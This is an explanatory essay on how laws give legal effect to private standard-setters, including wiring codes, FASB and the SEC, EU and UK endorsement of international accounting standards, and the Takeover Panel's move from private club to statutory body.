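# How statutes recognise private standard-setting bodies, and the safeguards that go with recognition

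## What does it mean for a statute to recognise a private rule-writer?

A standard is a shared rule or specification for doing something the same way each time, such as how thick a wire must be, how a company values its unsold stock or how a laboratory runs a test. Governments write some standards, but engineering societies, trade associations and professional institutes write others, and legislatures often give these private texts legal effect. American listed companies draw up their accounts under rules from the Financial Accounting Standards Board, a private body. In Britain the Takeover Panel, originally a private body, makes binding rules for company takeovers under an Act of Parliament. Products made to certain European technical standards are presumed to comply with European law.

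A statute recognises a private standard-setting body when a provision in the Act, or a decision that officials take under it, gives the body's rules legal effect. *OMB Circular A-119* (2016), the White House Office of Management and Budget's instructions to federal agencies, defines standards as rules, guidelines and characteristics that people use repeatedly for products and production methods, along with terminology, test methods, measurements and labelling. It excludes professional standards of personal conduct and institutional codes of ethics. Accounting and takeovers require a wider definition, in which a standard-setting body is any organisation outside government that writes rules or technical specifications for others to follow.

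Recognising a private rule-writer differs from copying its text, because recognition gives the private body a continuing role. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the federal workplace-safety agency, for example, borrowed extensively from a private electrical code for its own wiring standard, according to the Texas Department of Transportation's *National Electric Code (NEC)*. The borrowed wording became the government's own, and later changes to the private code could not alter it.

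### Writing, checking and enforcing

Writing a rule, checking whether people comply with it and punishing those who do not are three separate jobs, though arguments about private regulation often treat them as one. The National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), a private American body, writes the National Electrical Code, which the workplace-safety agency borrowed from. Nineteen panels and a coordinating committee revise the text every three years, according to *The National Electrical Code (NEC)*, a page from the electrical safety charity ESFI. The page adds that the code is not itself a law, although state and local laws commonly mandate it. The adopting law usually sets the rules on inspecting electrical work and licensing electricians, as the trade magazine Electrical Contractor explains in *Standing the Test of Time*. It usually sets the penalties too. For example, when the city of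 Grand Junction, Colorado, adopted the 1984 edition in *Ordinance No. 2278*, the council set its own punishments for breach.

Specialists call the checking conformity assessment. The Office of Management and Budget uses the term for any demonstration that a product, process, person or organisation meets specified requirements. That includes testing, inspection, certification by an outsider, a supplier's own declaration, and accreditation, which means checking that the checkers are competent.

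A legislature can hand over one of these jobs and keep the rest. Montana does so for overhead power and telephone lines, which fall under a different private text, the National Electrical Safety Code. Under the 1999 version of the law, Montana Code Annotated's *Application of national electrical safety code*, an engineers' institute publishes the code, the American National Standards Institute approves it, and a state commission must enforce it. A self-regulatory organisation, by contrast, is a body that an industry funds to write and enforce rules for its members, usually under a government agency. It can harm a particular firm directly, while a body that only writes rules can do harm only through a bad rule, so the two need different safeguards.

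### One clause in seven legal forms

Section 310.5 of the National Electrical Code sets the minimum thickness of electrical wire. A higher American wire gauge (AWG) number means a thinner wire. The 2023 edition set the minimum for copper at 14 AWG, about 1.6 millimetres across. The 2026 edition lets electricians use 16 AWG copper, about 1.3 millimetres across, on 10-amp circuits (Independent Electrical Contractors, *National Electrical Code® 2026 Changes to Chapter Three*, 2026). Whether an electrician may install the thinner wire depends on the legal form a state uses to recognise the code. Seven forms are in use across different fields, and they range roughly from weak to strong.

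The weakest form of recognition is as evidence of reasonable care. Suppose a state has no wiring law, an electrician installs 16 AWG wire while the 2023 edition is current, and the house burns down. Only the NFPA can change section 310.5, the section binds nobody, and no official can fine the electrician. But the owner can sue for negligence and show the jury that the wire was thinner than the industry's minimum. An electrician who had used 14 AWG could cite the same section in defence, but might still lose. Under New Mexico's model jury instruction, in NMOneSource's *Ordinary care; evidence*, compliance with an industry code "is evidence of ordinary care, but it is not conclusive".

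In 1986 Marvin Telecky was working on his house in Colorado when his aluminium ladder touched an uninsulated 7,200-volt line, killing him. His widow sued the utility. The trial judge told the jury that if the line met the National Electrical Safety Code, the law presumed that it followed accepted good engineering practice, and the jury found for the utility. The Colorado Supreme Court ordered a new trial. In *Yampa Valley Electric Ass'n v. Telecky*, Justice Erickson (1993) treated the code as a minimum for the industry and compliance with it as one circumstance for the jury to weigh.

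Incorporation by reference is a law's adoption of an outside document by naming it instead of reprinting it. In its fixed form, the law names one edition. In the Arkansas Department of Labor and Licensing's *The National Electrical Code*, for example, the state board "adopts and incorporates" the 2023 edition, except for a provision on ground-fault protection for heating and cooling equipment. Section 310.5 therefore binds everyone who does electrical work in the state, and 14 AWG stays the minimum even after the NFPA has published its 2026 edition, because only the board can change the law. An electrician who uses thinner wire faces any penalties the state has set and is also in a much weaker position in a civil suit. In *Frederick R. Jenkins v. Starrett Corporation*, a case about the grounding of an outdoor ice machine, a North Carolina court held that the code has the force of law once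 the state has adopted it, and that a violation is negligence *per se*, meaning that the breach itself proves the carelessness. Violating an adopted code can thus settle the question of negligence against a defendant, while complying with it may only help the defence.

A moving reference adopts a standard "as amended from time to time", or names no edition. Montana's line-construction law, for example, requires conformity with the National Electrical Safety Code and gives no date in its main provision (*Montana Code Annotated*, 2023). If a state treated the wiring code the same way, 16 AWG wire would become lawful when the new edition took effect, without a vote by any legislator or state official. The change would bind the same people and carry the same penalties as under a fixed reference, but the NFPA would control the content. Independent Electrical Contractors recounts that opponents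 of the thinner wire appealed within the NFPA's process, and that the dispute ended only a few days before printing. In a state with a moving reference, the people who decided that private appeal would also have decided whether state law allowed the wire.

Under a presumption of conformity, the law states a general duty, such as a duty to make wiring safe, and presumes that anyone who follows a named standard has met it, unless someone shows otherwise. Everyone must meet the duty, but they don't have to follow section 310.5 to do so. Under a presumption tied to the 2023 edition, an electrician could use 16 AWG wire but would have to prove its safety some other way, which may cost more than buying the thicker wire. Who can change the clause depends on whether the statute refers to one fixed edition or to whichever edition is current. The Colorado utilities rule behind the Telecky instruction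 used both kinds of reference. It set the edition dated September 26, 1983 as the minimum, then presumed good practice for any plant that met the edition in force when the utility built it.

A presumption can be severe for the opposing party in a lawsuit, even though it leaves people free to depart from the standard. Erickson thought this presumption almost impossible for a plaintiff to rebut, because the practice of an entire industry supported it. The court refused to apply it partly because the utility had opted out of the commission's jurisdiction, so no rule or statute supported the presumption. A statute can give the private text still more weight. In FindLaw's *Colorado Revised Statutes*, current to January 2025, proof that an overhead line met the code in force at installation "establishes the highest degree of care" against certain classes of claimant.

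Under endorsement, a public authority must approve each private standard before it binds anyone. In the wiring example, the NFPA would send its new section 310.5 to a state board, which could accept or refuse it. Until the board accepted it, the old minimum would bind electricians, with the usual penalties for using thinner wire. Minnesota's practice comes close, although the result there is a fixed edition. Its NEC 2026 Adoption Review Committee's *Summary of Significant 2026 NEC® Changes* (2026) goes through the new code clause by clause before adoption, with the new wire sizes at line 44 and columns for marking whether a change raises concern. Endorsement leaves the public authority with more control than a moving reference does, so the order from weak to strong is only rough. Endorsement also creates a permanent arrangement in which officials expect a steady supply of private rules and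 commit themselves to considering each one.

Recognition can also apply to the body itself. The Congressional Research Service's *Private Sector* (2025) describes how the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, recognises the Financial Accounting Standards Board in this way. Recognition of a body covers whatever it writes within its field, whereas a moving reference covers new versions of one document. If a state designated the NFPA as its authority on wiring, a wholly new code on home batteries could therefore count as well as the next version of section 310.5. If the NFPA changed the wire rule, electricians throughout the state would have to follow it, and the designating agency would punish those who did not. The agency would have more control over the organisation than over the text, since it could attach conditions, supervise the budget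 or withdraw the designation.

The strongest form of recognition is a direct statutory power to make binding rules, which the Takeover Panel now has. If the NFPA had such a power, it could amend section 310.5 on its own authority, and the change would bind everyone the Act covers. An electrician who used thinner wire would face the sanctions set out in the Act, which the NFPA itself might impose. The legislature would have to pass another Act to remove the power.

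### Incorporation by reference in American federal law

The United States has the most explicit rules on the fixed form, set out in a statute, a circular and a regulation. Section 12(d) of the statute, the U.S. Congress' *National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995* (1995), requires all federal agencies to use technical standards from "voluntary consensus standards bodies" to carry out their policies. An agency may use other standards if complying would conflict with other law or be "otherwise impractical", but its head must send an explanation to the Office of Management and Budget, which reports to Congress each year. The duty is weaker in practice because the Office of Management and Budget lets each agency judge what is impractical, and counts a standard as impractical if it would not meet the agency's needs or would be less useful than another.

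Circular A-119 also settles which bodies qualify. A voluntary consensus standards body must have five attributes:

- openness, so that interested parties can take part on equal terms and see how the process works;
- balance, meaning that a broad range of parties is involved and no single interest dominates;
- due process, with published procedures, adequate notice, time to study drafts and a fair way of resolving conflicting views;
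- an impartial appeals process for procedural complaints;
- consensus, which means general agreement and not necessarily unanimity.

These conditions govern how a body works and do not guarantee a good rule. They are not absolute, since an agency may use private standards from other sources where no suitable consensus standard exists. The agency also keeps the authority to decide how much risk is acceptable.

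The Office of the Federal Register's *Incorporation by Reference* (2018), a regulation at 1 CFR Part 51, sets out how federal agencies incorporate standards into their rules. Agencies must publish their rules in the *Federal Register*, the government's official gazette, but Congress treats material that is "reasonably available" to the people it affects as published if a rule incorporates it with the approval of the gazette's Director. To use this exception, an agency first summarises the standard in its proposed rule and discusses how interested people can obtain it. It then asks the Director for approval at least 20 working days before submitting the final rule, and places a copy of the standard on file. The final rule must give the publication's title, date, edition, author, publisher and identification number, and make clear that the publication is a requirement.

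Approval covers only that edition, not later amendments. To adopt the next edition, the agency must publish a notice and amend the *Code of Federal Regulations*, the compilation of federal rules in force. This keeps the decision with a public official but delays updates. The Office of Management and Budget asks agencies to review each incorporated standard every three to five years, and suggests a shortened procedure for uncontroversial updates. If a code were revised every three years, an agency that reviewed it every five would regularly fall one edition behind and sometimes two, even if it never missed a review.

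The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal measurement agency, keeps the official count of standards incorporated by reference. In late August 2026, its *Standards Incorporated by Reference (SIBR) Database* held 20,071 records covering 8,463 unique standards. This total differs from the number of private standards in force because NIST describes the database as a historical collection and includes standards that government wrote for its own use. The database also leaves out some large categories, such as aircraft airworthiness directives and approvals of state air-quality plans. The count still shows that the documents number in the thousands.

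### Reasons for recognition, and two worries

The most obvious reason for a statute to recognise a private rule-writer is expertise. Independent Electrical Contractors counted more than 4,000 public proposals and almost 2,000 comments on the 2026 wiring code, and few state electrical boards could find the staff to review so many. A related reason is cost. The Office of Management and Budget's first stated goal for using private standards is to save the government the cost of developing its own, and it also hopes to make compliance cheaper for business.

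Speed is a weaker argument for private rule-writing than its supporters tend to assume. A private body can revise its rules on a regular timetable without waiting for a legislature, but the thinner wire took two revision cycles to win approval. Its backers failed in 2023, when opponents said the data were insufficient, and succeeded in 2026 after supplying more.

The last reason is that the same private standard can be used in many countries. A firm that sells in several countries would rather meet one specification than a different one in each, and trade law also pushes governments towards common standards. The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade requires members to base their mandatory technical rules for products on relevant international standards where these exist, unless those standards would be ineffective or inappropriate for the member's purpose.

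Two old worries weigh against these reasons. One is capture, the bending of a rule-maker's decisions towards the interests of those it regulates, or of others with power over it. Some of the people who know most about wire also sell it. The 2026 edition also approved a thinner size of copper-clad aluminium wire, and Graser (2025), writing for the manufacturer Copperweld in *2026 NEC Edition References 14 AWG Copper-Clad Aluminum*, welcomed it as "a milestone". A commercial gain does not prove capture, and the panels insisted on more data before they agreed, but such gains explain why balance is among the five attributes. Balance is hard to achieve because fees and the way a body runs its meetings can keep out small firms, public interest groups and ordinary citizens, as the Office of Management and Budget acknowledges.

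The other worry is that private rule-writers are not accountable to the public. Voters can remove a legislator who passes a bad wiring law, but they have no such power over the members of a code-making panel. They may also be unable to read the rule for free, since standard-setting bodies often own the copyright in their texts and sell copies. When the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) consulted on its circular, some respondents wanted every incorporated standard free online, while others defended the existing law and pointed out that many bodies already offered read-only access. OMB left the meaning of "reasonably available" to the Office of the Federal Register, which required agencies to explain how people can obtain a standard but did not require free access.

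The public authority and the private body may also each disclaim responsibility. An agency can say it relied on the experts, who can say they wrote a voluntary code for some other purpose. Erickson saw a version of this problem in the Telecky case: a code that gives the electricity industry uniform construction requirements does not by itself settle what a utility owes to a man on a ladder beside its line.

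## How did private accounting standards become law?

Accounting standards are rules for measuring a company's finances and presenting the results. For example, they determine when a firm may count a sale as income and how it values a loan that the borrower may never repay. Investors use accounts to compare companies, and a change in a single rule can raise or lower reported profits across an industry. In the United States, a public agency recognises the private body that writes the rules, and new rules take effect without the agency's approval. The European Union examines each standard before it becomes binding. Britain uses both methods for different sets of accounts.

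### An agency that left the drafting to others

Two Acts of 1933 and 1934 gave the American government the power to prescribe how companies that sell securities to the public draw up their accounts, and the second Act created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to use that power. The SEC, which still has the power, left most of the drafting to accountants. In 1938 it announced that it would presume accounts to be misleading if they followed principles without "substantial authoritative support". In practice, companies found that support in the bulletins of the accountants' professional institute. Part-time committees of the institute wrote the standards until 1973, when the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), with full-time members, took over.

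The SEC formally recognised the new body, FASB, on December 20, 1973, and said it would treat FASB's pronouncements as authoritative unless it decided otherwise. The SEC (2003) recalled in a policy statement that it did so because the private sector's expertise and resources would benefit investors. The securities Acts set no conditions that FASB had to meet.

FASB's standards bind companies through another SEC rule. Under Regulation S-X, which governs the form of accounts, the SEC presumes that accounts are misleading if they depart from generally accepted accounting principles, even if the company explains the departure in a note. The presumption applies unless the SEC has provided otherwise. When FASB changes a standard, it therefore changes what a listed company must do, without a vote by the SEC's commissioners.

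This arrangement rested on the SEC's own policy until two large American companies, Enron and WorldCom, collapsed amid accounting fraud. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which became law on July 30, 2002. Section 108 set out, for the first time, the requirements a private accounting body must meet before the SEC may recognise its standards.

### The conditions in section 108

Section 108 permits the SEC to recognise as "generally accepted" the principles of any standard-setting body that meets a list of conditions. It does not name FASB or limit the number of bodies the SEC may recognise. Seventeen days after the Act became law, FASB's chairman, Robert Herz, and the chairman of its parent foundation, Manuel Johnson, wrote to the SEC to ask that FASB remain the designated body. The SEC agreed in its policy statement of April 25, 2003, in which it assessed FASB against the conditions.

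The body must be a private entity, so the SEC cannot use section 108 to recognise another government office, although it can always write a standard itself. FASB belongs to the Financial Accounting Foundation, which appoints and employs its members and oversees their work.

The body must also have a board of trustees that serves the public interest. Most of the trustees must have had no association with a registered audit firm while serving or in the two years before. The Act defines an associated person to include a partner or professional employee who shares in the firm's profits, or acts on its behalf, in connection with audit reports. Just under half the trustees could therefore be serving audit partners. The rule does not limit how many trustees can be executives of the companies whose accounts FASB's standards govern, and it does not cover the people who write the standards. The SEC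 accepted that FASB's parent foundation met the majority requirement, saying it "has been informed" of this and mentioning no check of its own. It based its belief that the foundation serves the public interest on its past relationship with the foundation.

A recognised body must draw its funding from a fee created by section 109 of the Act. Only a recognised body can receive the fee, so on a strict reading no body could have qualified. The SEC avoided this problem by recognising FASB in April 2003, before FASB had received any of the money, expecting that it soon would.

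The next condition requires the body to have procedures for considering changes promptly and to decide on them by majority vote. FASB had seven members at the time, so four of them could change the accounting rules for every American listed company. Congress put speed ahead of the consensus that the Office of Management and Budget looks for in technical standards bodies. A body that regularly adopted standards by four votes to three would struggle to show general agreement.

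When writing standards, the body must consider whether they keep up with changes in business and how far convergence with international standards is necessary or appropriate in the public interest and for the protection of investors. Since this is only a duty to consider, FASB can study an international standard and reject it. The SEC also expected FASB to consider relying more on broad principles and less on detailed rules, a question Congress had ordered the SEC to study within a year of the Act.

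Lastly, the SEC must find that the body has the capacity to help it carry out the securities laws. At a minimum, the body must be capable of improving the accuracy and effectiveness of financial reporting and the protection of investors. This condition lets the SEC refuse a body that meets the organisational conditions on trustees, funding and voting but writes poor standards. The SEC made the finding for FASB in a single sentence and cited no study of whether FASB's existing standards had improved reporting. After a year of accounting scandals, that was thin support for the statement's most important finding.

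### A compulsory fee

Before 2002 the Foundation had to raise FASB's money itself, partly from audit firms and companies with an interest in the standards. Section 109, codified in the United States Code's *Public Company Accounting Reform and Corporate Responsibility* (2019), makes FASB's entire budget payable from an annual accounting support fee. A collection agent charges the fee to companies with registered securities.

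Each company's share of the fee is its average monthly stock market value over the 12 months before the budget year, divided by the total for all the companies that pay. If the fee came to $40 million, a company with 2 per cent of the total market value would pay $800,000. The fee may vary between classes of company, but total fees cannot exceed the budget.

A company that dislikes a standard cannot withhold the fee, so the fee protects FASB from the firms it writes rules for. The fee also gives FASB some protection from Congress, because it does not count as public money and Congress does not have to appropriate it each year. FASB may earn money in other ways, such as by selling publications, if the SEC judges that the income does not endanger FASB's actual or perceived independence.

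The SEC reviews the fee, and the Foundation submits FASB's budget for review each year. Congress gave the SEC more control over the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a non-profit corporation that the same Act created to supervise auditors. The SEC must approve that board's budget, and it must approve each of the board's rules, including its auditing standards, before they take effect. It can also amend the rules afterwards. Congress did not apply this procedure to accounting standards. The yearly review still gives the SEC some influence over FASB's income. In 2003 the SEC said it would consider requests for a larger budget if a shortage of staff was slowing FASB down.

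### What the SEC asked for in 2003

The SEC attached several expectations to its recognition. The Foundation should notify the SEC before it appoints a trustee or a member of FASB, discuss the choice with the SEC and consider its views, although the Foundation makes the final decision. When the SEC's staff refer an accounting problem to FASB, FASB should address it in good time. If FASB thinks the problem is unsuitable, or cannot resolve it by the time the SEC wants, it should promptly tell the SEC and suggest another solution. FASB should also make its staff and information reasonably available to help the SEC understand a standard.

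In the same statement, the SEC addressed FASB's independence, saying that it leaves the outcome of particular projects to FASB, provided that the results serve "investor protection". Since the SEC decides what protects investors, this condition lets it object to almost any standard. The SEC already had influence over appointments. In 1996 the Foundation changed the make-up of its board, in consultation with the SEC, to bring in more people without a special interest in the standards.

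The SEC promised to monitor FASB and to revise its statement if FASB no longer met the conditions. Because the SEC issued the statement as a policy rather than a rule, it did not have to ask for public comment first. Some lawyers have since argued that the recognition was unlawful.

### European endorsement, one standard at a time

In Regulation 1606/2002, the European Parliament and the Council required companies listed in the European Union to use international accounting standards in their consolidated accounts from 2005. These accounts combine a parent company with its subsidiaries. The standards come from the International Accounting Standards Board (IASB), a private body in London that serves many countries. The Parliament and the Council adopted the IASB's existing standards as a starting point but did not commit themselves to its future ones. Under Article 3, the European Commission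 decides whether to adopt each standard, and a standard it has not adopted has no force in European law.

The Commission may adopt a standard only if it passes three tests:

- the standard must not conflict with the principle that accounts give a true and fair view of a company's finances;
- it must be "conducive to the European public good";
- it must produce information that is understandable, relevant, reliable and comparable enough for people to make economic decisions and judge how well managers have looked after the company.

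The Regulation does not define the public good, so the second test can cover concerns beyond accounting, such as the stability of banks. A private body, the European Financial Reporting Advisory Group, first studies the standard and recommends whether to adopt it. The Commission then puts a draft to a committee of the member states. Since 2008 the Parliament and the Council have each been able to block the result. If nobody does, the Commission publishes the standard in the Official Journal as part of a European regulation.

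The Commission used this power most visibly in November 2004, when it adopted the standard IAS 39 with two parts removed, a change known as the carve-out. IAS 39 covers financial instruments such as loans, deposits and derivatives.

One of the deleted passages let a company choose to record its debts at their current market value. A bank in trouble could then report a gain, because its debts would lose value as investors began to doubt that it would repay them. The European Central Bank and bank supervisors had worried about how companies would use the option. The other deletion concerned hedging, which means buying one financial instrument to cancel out the risk in another. Many banks hedge the interest-rate risk on their customers' current accounts, treating the whole pool of deposits as long-term money because most customers leave their balances in place. IAS 39 did not allow this treatment,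 because any customer could withdraw the next day. Banks complained that the hedges would make their reported profits swing, with no offsetting change recorded for the deposits, and the Commission removed the wording that ruled the treatment out.

The IASB narrowed the market-value option in June 2005, and the Commission adopted the new version that November. The carve-out therefore led the IASB to change one rule, but the exception for hedging stayed, which left Europe with its own version of an international standard. This disadvantaged companies that used the exception. In 2007 the SEC began to accept foreign companies' accounts under international standards without a reconciliation to American ones, but only if the accounts followed the IASB's own text.

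### Britain's two routes

Britain kept the European method after it left the Union, but regulations made in 2019 gave the power to adopt standards to the Secretary of State, who delegated it in May 2021 to a new UK Endorsement Board. The legal tests closely follow the European ones, with the long-term public good of the United Kingdom in place of the European public good. The British tests are more specific about the public good, and require the Board to consider whether a standard is likely to improve financial reporting, what its costs and benefits will be, and whether it could harm the economy, including economic growth.

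Similar tests can still produce different results. IFRS 17, the international standard on insurance contracts, forbids insurers to group policies issued more than a year apart. The Commission adopted the standard in 2021 with an optional exemption from that rule for some contracts. The UK Endorsement Board adopted it in 2022 without the exemption.

Company law requires the international standards only for the consolidated accounts of companies with securities on a regulated market, according to the UK government's consultation paper *Modernising Corporate Reporting to support long-term economic growth* (2026). Certain companies on smaller markets must also use them. Most other British companies may use domestic standards, which have a much simpler legal basis.

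Section 464 of the Companies Act 2006 defines accounting standards as statements of accounting practice issued by any body that ministers name in regulations. It sets no conditions on the body's trustees, funding or voting, and no test for individual standards. The section re-enacts one from the Companies Act 1985, according to the explanatory notes to the *Companies Act 2006* (2006).

Ministers have prescribed the Financial Reporting Council as the body that sets British standards. It is a private company limited by guarantee, but the Secretary of State appoints its chair. For limited liability partnerships, the law names the Council directly instead of leaving ministers to prescribe a body, as Better Regulation's *Regulation 25 Accounting standards* shows. Irish law also prescribes the Council, as a Better Regulation text from 2018 records, so standards written by a company registered in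 England have legal recognition in Ireland. British ministers have also used section 464 to recognise American and Japanese standard setters, through the *Accounting Standards (Prescribed Bodies) (United States of America and Japan) Regulations 2015* (2015).

Accounts must give a true and fair view, and this public principle overrides all these private standards, including the Council's. The UK government explains that a company may depart from a standard, or disclose more than it requires, if that is necessary to give a true and fair view.

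In September 2026 the government proposed to change that balance by removing the detailed accounting rules from the Companies Act and its regulations. Any rules still needed would move to the Council's standards, which would become the only source of detail. Small and medium-sized companies, broadly those with turnover below £54 million and fewer than 250 employees, would only have to comply with their standard, and would no longer have to ask whether the result was true and fair. The government had heard that this question leads to very few adjustments in small companies' accounts, and asked for evidence on whether removing it would make accounts less useful. Replies to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Modernising corporate reporting* (2026) were due by November 30, 2026.

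The law presumes that the very smallest companies' accounts are true and fair if they include a short list of disclosures, although the government accepts that such accounts are widely thought not to meet that test. The government would replace the presumption with a duty to follow the standard for micro-entities. That would be more honest, and would also make the Council's text the companies' entire obligation.

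### The plan to replace the Financial Reporting Council

The Council may therefore gain more to write while its own legal status remains unsettled. Its troubles date from 2018, when the construction and services company Carillion collapsed and critics asked why auditors and their regulator had not foreseen it. In December of that year, Sir John Kingman's review of the Council recommended replacing it with an independent statutory regulator, the Audit, Reporting and Governance Authority, which would answer to Parliament and have new powers. The UK government's *Independent review financial reporting council initial consultation recommendations* records that the review made 83 recommendations and that ministers accepted the case for reform.

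No government has carried out the plan. The Conservatives shelved the bill in November 2023, and Labour revived it in its first King's Speech, as City AM's *Labour scraps Audit Reform Bill to ‘avoid’ costs on firms* recounts. Labour then dropped it in January 2026. Mondaq's *Audit reform government abandons plans to consult on reforms* summarises the three reasons that the minister responsible, Blair McDougall, gave in a letter: the government was prioritising economic growth and lighter burdens on companies, progress had been made since 2018, and parliamentary time was under pressure.

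*Government abandons audit reform bill*, from the chartered accountants' institute ICAEW, reports that McDougall still promised to put the Council on "a proper statutory footing, as soon as parliamentary time allows". The Council's chief executive, Richard Moriarty, welcomed the promise and said the change would close gaps in the Council's powers to gather information. But in Board Agenda's *Government kills off audit reform bill* (2026), Anne Kiem of the Chartered Institute of Internal Auditors called the decision to drop the bill "deeply disappointing" and urged ministers to make the Council's legal footing a priority. ICAEW, whose members the Council oversees, did not know what the promise meant, according to its *2026 what's next for regulatory reform*.

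In November 2026 the Treasury decided to keep the Council's oversight of actuaries voluntary and contractual rather than statutory, according to Professional Pensions' *Government confirms it will not move forward with actuarial regulation reform* (2026). The replacement authority is therefore no longer expected, and the promised statutory footing has no date. The Council still writes accounting standards as a company that ministers have prescribed under section 464.

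### When the public authority dislikes a standard

The designs differ most when a private body adopts a standard that the public authority thinks is wrong.

| Public authority and private body | If the authority does nothing | What the authority can do about the standard | What it can do about the body |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC and FASB | The standard binds companies | Refuse to accept it, or write a different rule | Revise or withdraw recognition, or recognise another body |
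| European Commission and IASB | The standard has no legal force | Refuse it, delay it or leave parts out | Very little, since the IASB serves many countries |
| UK Endorsement Board and IASB | The standard has no legal force | Refuse to adopt it | Very little, for the same reason |
| British ministers and the Financial Reporting Council | The standard applies | Change the law around it, since section 464 contains no veto | Prescribe a different body |

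The SEC has the widest choice because it kept the power to set standards itself, which section 108 expressly preserves. It had already used that power against FASB in 1978. FASB had decided that oil and gas companies must deduct the cost of a dry well from profits at once, but many smaller producers preferred to spread the cost over later years. The SEC allowed both methods, and FASB suspended the main part of its standard early in 1979.

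Such refusals have been rare, which the SEC attributed in 2003 partly to its respect for FASB's independence. A less flattering possibility is that the SEC seldom needs to reject a standard because it comments on appointments, refers problems and reviews the budget, and so can make its objections known before the standard is final. Outsiders can read and dispute a formal refusal, but this earlier influence is harder for them to see. Companies have also applied pressure, taking their fights over stock options and fair value to Congress.

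The Commission has a stronger veto than the SEC because every standard needs its consent, so it can use delay as a bargaining tool when the SEC cannot. But the Regulation does not empower it to write a replacement. It can delete a passage from an international standard, as it did with IAS 39, and companies are then free to do what the passage had forbidden. If it rejects a whole standard, companies must keep using the old one or do without a standard. The Commission rejected IFRS 14, an interim standard for companies whose prices a regulator controls, and chose to wait for a permanent one.

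British ministers have the least precise means of control. They could replace the Financial Reporting Council as the prescribed body, but that would be a drastic response to one bad standard, and few other organisations could take over the work. At present they can also rely on the detailed rules in the Companies Act, which the Council cannot change. If the proposals of September 2026 become law, most of those rules will move into the Council's own standards, and a minister who disliked one of those standards would have to legislate to restore a statutory rule.

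## How did the Takeover Panel go from a private club to a statutory rule-maker?

The Companies Act 2006 lets ministers choose who sets British accounting standards, but it gives the Panel on Takeovers and Mergers direct power to make rules for company takeovers. In a takeover, a bidder buys enough of a company's shares to control it. The Panel's rules, known as the Takeover Code, bind bidders and the companies they want to buy, and don't need approval from ministers or Parliament. Before 2006, the Panel had run much the same system for 38 years without legal powers.

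The Takeover Panel says the Code's main purpose is to ensure that the target company's shareholders are treated fairly. They must have the chance to decide on a bid, and those who hold the same class of share must receive equivalent terms. Anyone who reaches 30 per cent of the votes, alone or with allies, must therefore offer to buy out the other shareholders. The target's directors may not obstruct a bid unless its shareholders agree. The Panel leaves the commercial merits of a bid to the shareholders, and questions of competition and national security to the government.

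### Enforcement without legal powers

Mukwiri's *The Myth of Tactical Litigation in UK Takeovers* recounts that in the 1950s some directors defeated bids for their companies without consulting the shareholders. The Governor of the Bank of England responded in 1959 with notes on good conduct, but they proved too weak. The Bank then took a leading part in setting up the Panel in March 1968.

The Court of Appeal's *R v Panel on Takeovers and Mergers ex parte Datafin plc* (1987) describes how the Panel worked when it was still a private body. It had about twelve members. The Bank of England appointed the chairman and deputy chairman, and bodies representing bankers, insurers, pension funds, accountants, industry and the Stock Exchange each sent a representative. A permanent staff, the Executive, gave day-to-day rulings. The Code stated that it did not have the force of law, but that people who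 ignored it might lose the use of Britain's securities markets.

The Panel could reprimand an offender in private or censure them in public, but it relied on others for anything harsher. The Stock Exchange treated a breach of the Code as misconduct by its members, for which it could expel them, and did not let them reopen the Panel's findings. In 1983 the Department of Trade and Industry left takeovers of public companies out of its detailed rules for securities dealers, and said it expected bidders to use an authorised dealer, against whom the City's institutions could enforce the Code. If authorised dealers refused to serve a bidder, which became known as cold-shouldering, the bidder would struggle to make an offer. Paul Davies, in the University of Oxford's *Enforcing the Takeover Panel's Decisions* (2018), points out that these outside sanctions had gaps and did not follow automatically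 when the Panel found a breach.

### The Datafin case

In November 1986 two bidders were competing for McCorquodale, an English printing company. Datafin, which some of McCorquodale's managers had formed, offered 315p a share in cash. Norton Opax offered its own shares, worth 340.7p for each McCorquodale share when it announced the bid, or 303.3p in cash.

The Kuwait Investment Office, a large investor, had helped to underwrite Norton Opax's cash offer and would earn about £350,000 if the bid succeeded and £35,000 if it failed. On November 17 it bought about 2.4 million McCorquodale shares at 315.5p, well above Norton Opax's cash price, and committed them to Norton Opax's bid. Three days later the bid passed 50 per cent.

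Datafin complained that the two had acted in concert, meaning they had an agreement or understanding to win control together. The Code restricted what a bidder or its allies could pay outside the bidder's offer. The Panel found too little evidence of an agreement and dismissed the complaint. Datafin asked the High Court for judicial review, in which a court examines whether a public body has acted lawfully and fairly. The judge refused permission on November 25, and the Court of Appeal began hearing the case that afternoon.

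All three appeal judges rejected the Panel's argument that courts could review only bodies whose power came from legislation or the royal prerogative. Sir John Donaldson, who presided, suggested that a body might be open to review if its work had "a public element" and its power did not rest solely on the consent of those it governed. Lord Justice Lloyd said that a body with statutory power is clearly reviewable and a private arbitrator appointed by contract is not. For bodies between these extremes, he considered the nature of their power as well as its source.

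The Panel met the test because the government had built it into its own system of regulation, backed by statutory penalties, and because bidders had to submit to it. The Panel's lawyers replied that if it behaved unfairly, it would lose the market's support or Parliament would step in. Donaldson asked how long that would take and who would help the victims in the meantime. Lloyd thought self-regulation made review more appropriate, since nobody else supervised the Panel.

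Datafin still lost, because the court found nothing wrong with the Panel's decision. Donaldson also wanted the courts to interfere little, because thousands of people trade shares in reliance on the Panel's rulings and a bidder could sue simply to delay a rival. The court's role, he said, should be "historic rather than contemporaneous", meaning that the Panel's rulings would stand during a bid and a court would usually only declare afterwards that the Panel had made a mistake. He expected a court to quash a decision only if the Panel had acted unfairly.

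This restraint left a losing bidder with little to gain from judicial review, since a later declaration would not give it the company it had failed to buy. The court could still clear someone whom the Panel had wrongly disciplined, and guide the Panel in later cases.

### A directive the Panel had resisted

From 1987 the Panel opposed plans for a European directive on takeovers. A directive requires member states to achieve a result through their own law, and the Panel feared that statutory rules would be rigid and encourage tactical litigation, in which one side sues to delay a bid. In 1999 it said that only "having no Directive at all" would remove the risk.

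Mukwiri argues that the Panel had little evidence for this fear and was mainly worried about losing its policies. He cites a five-year study by Deakin and others that found tactical litigation to be very rare in Britain. But that study covered the private system, so it could not show what would happen under a statute. The Panel's opposition softened from 2000 as the drafts added protection against lawsuits. The final text let national courts decline to hear cases that might affect a bid.

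The European Union adopted the Takeovers Directive on April 21, 2004, and gave member states until May 20, 2006 to put it into national law. The Directive drew heavily on the British Code, but a private code that disclaimed legal force could not satisfy it. The government therefore had to give the Panel a statutory basis.

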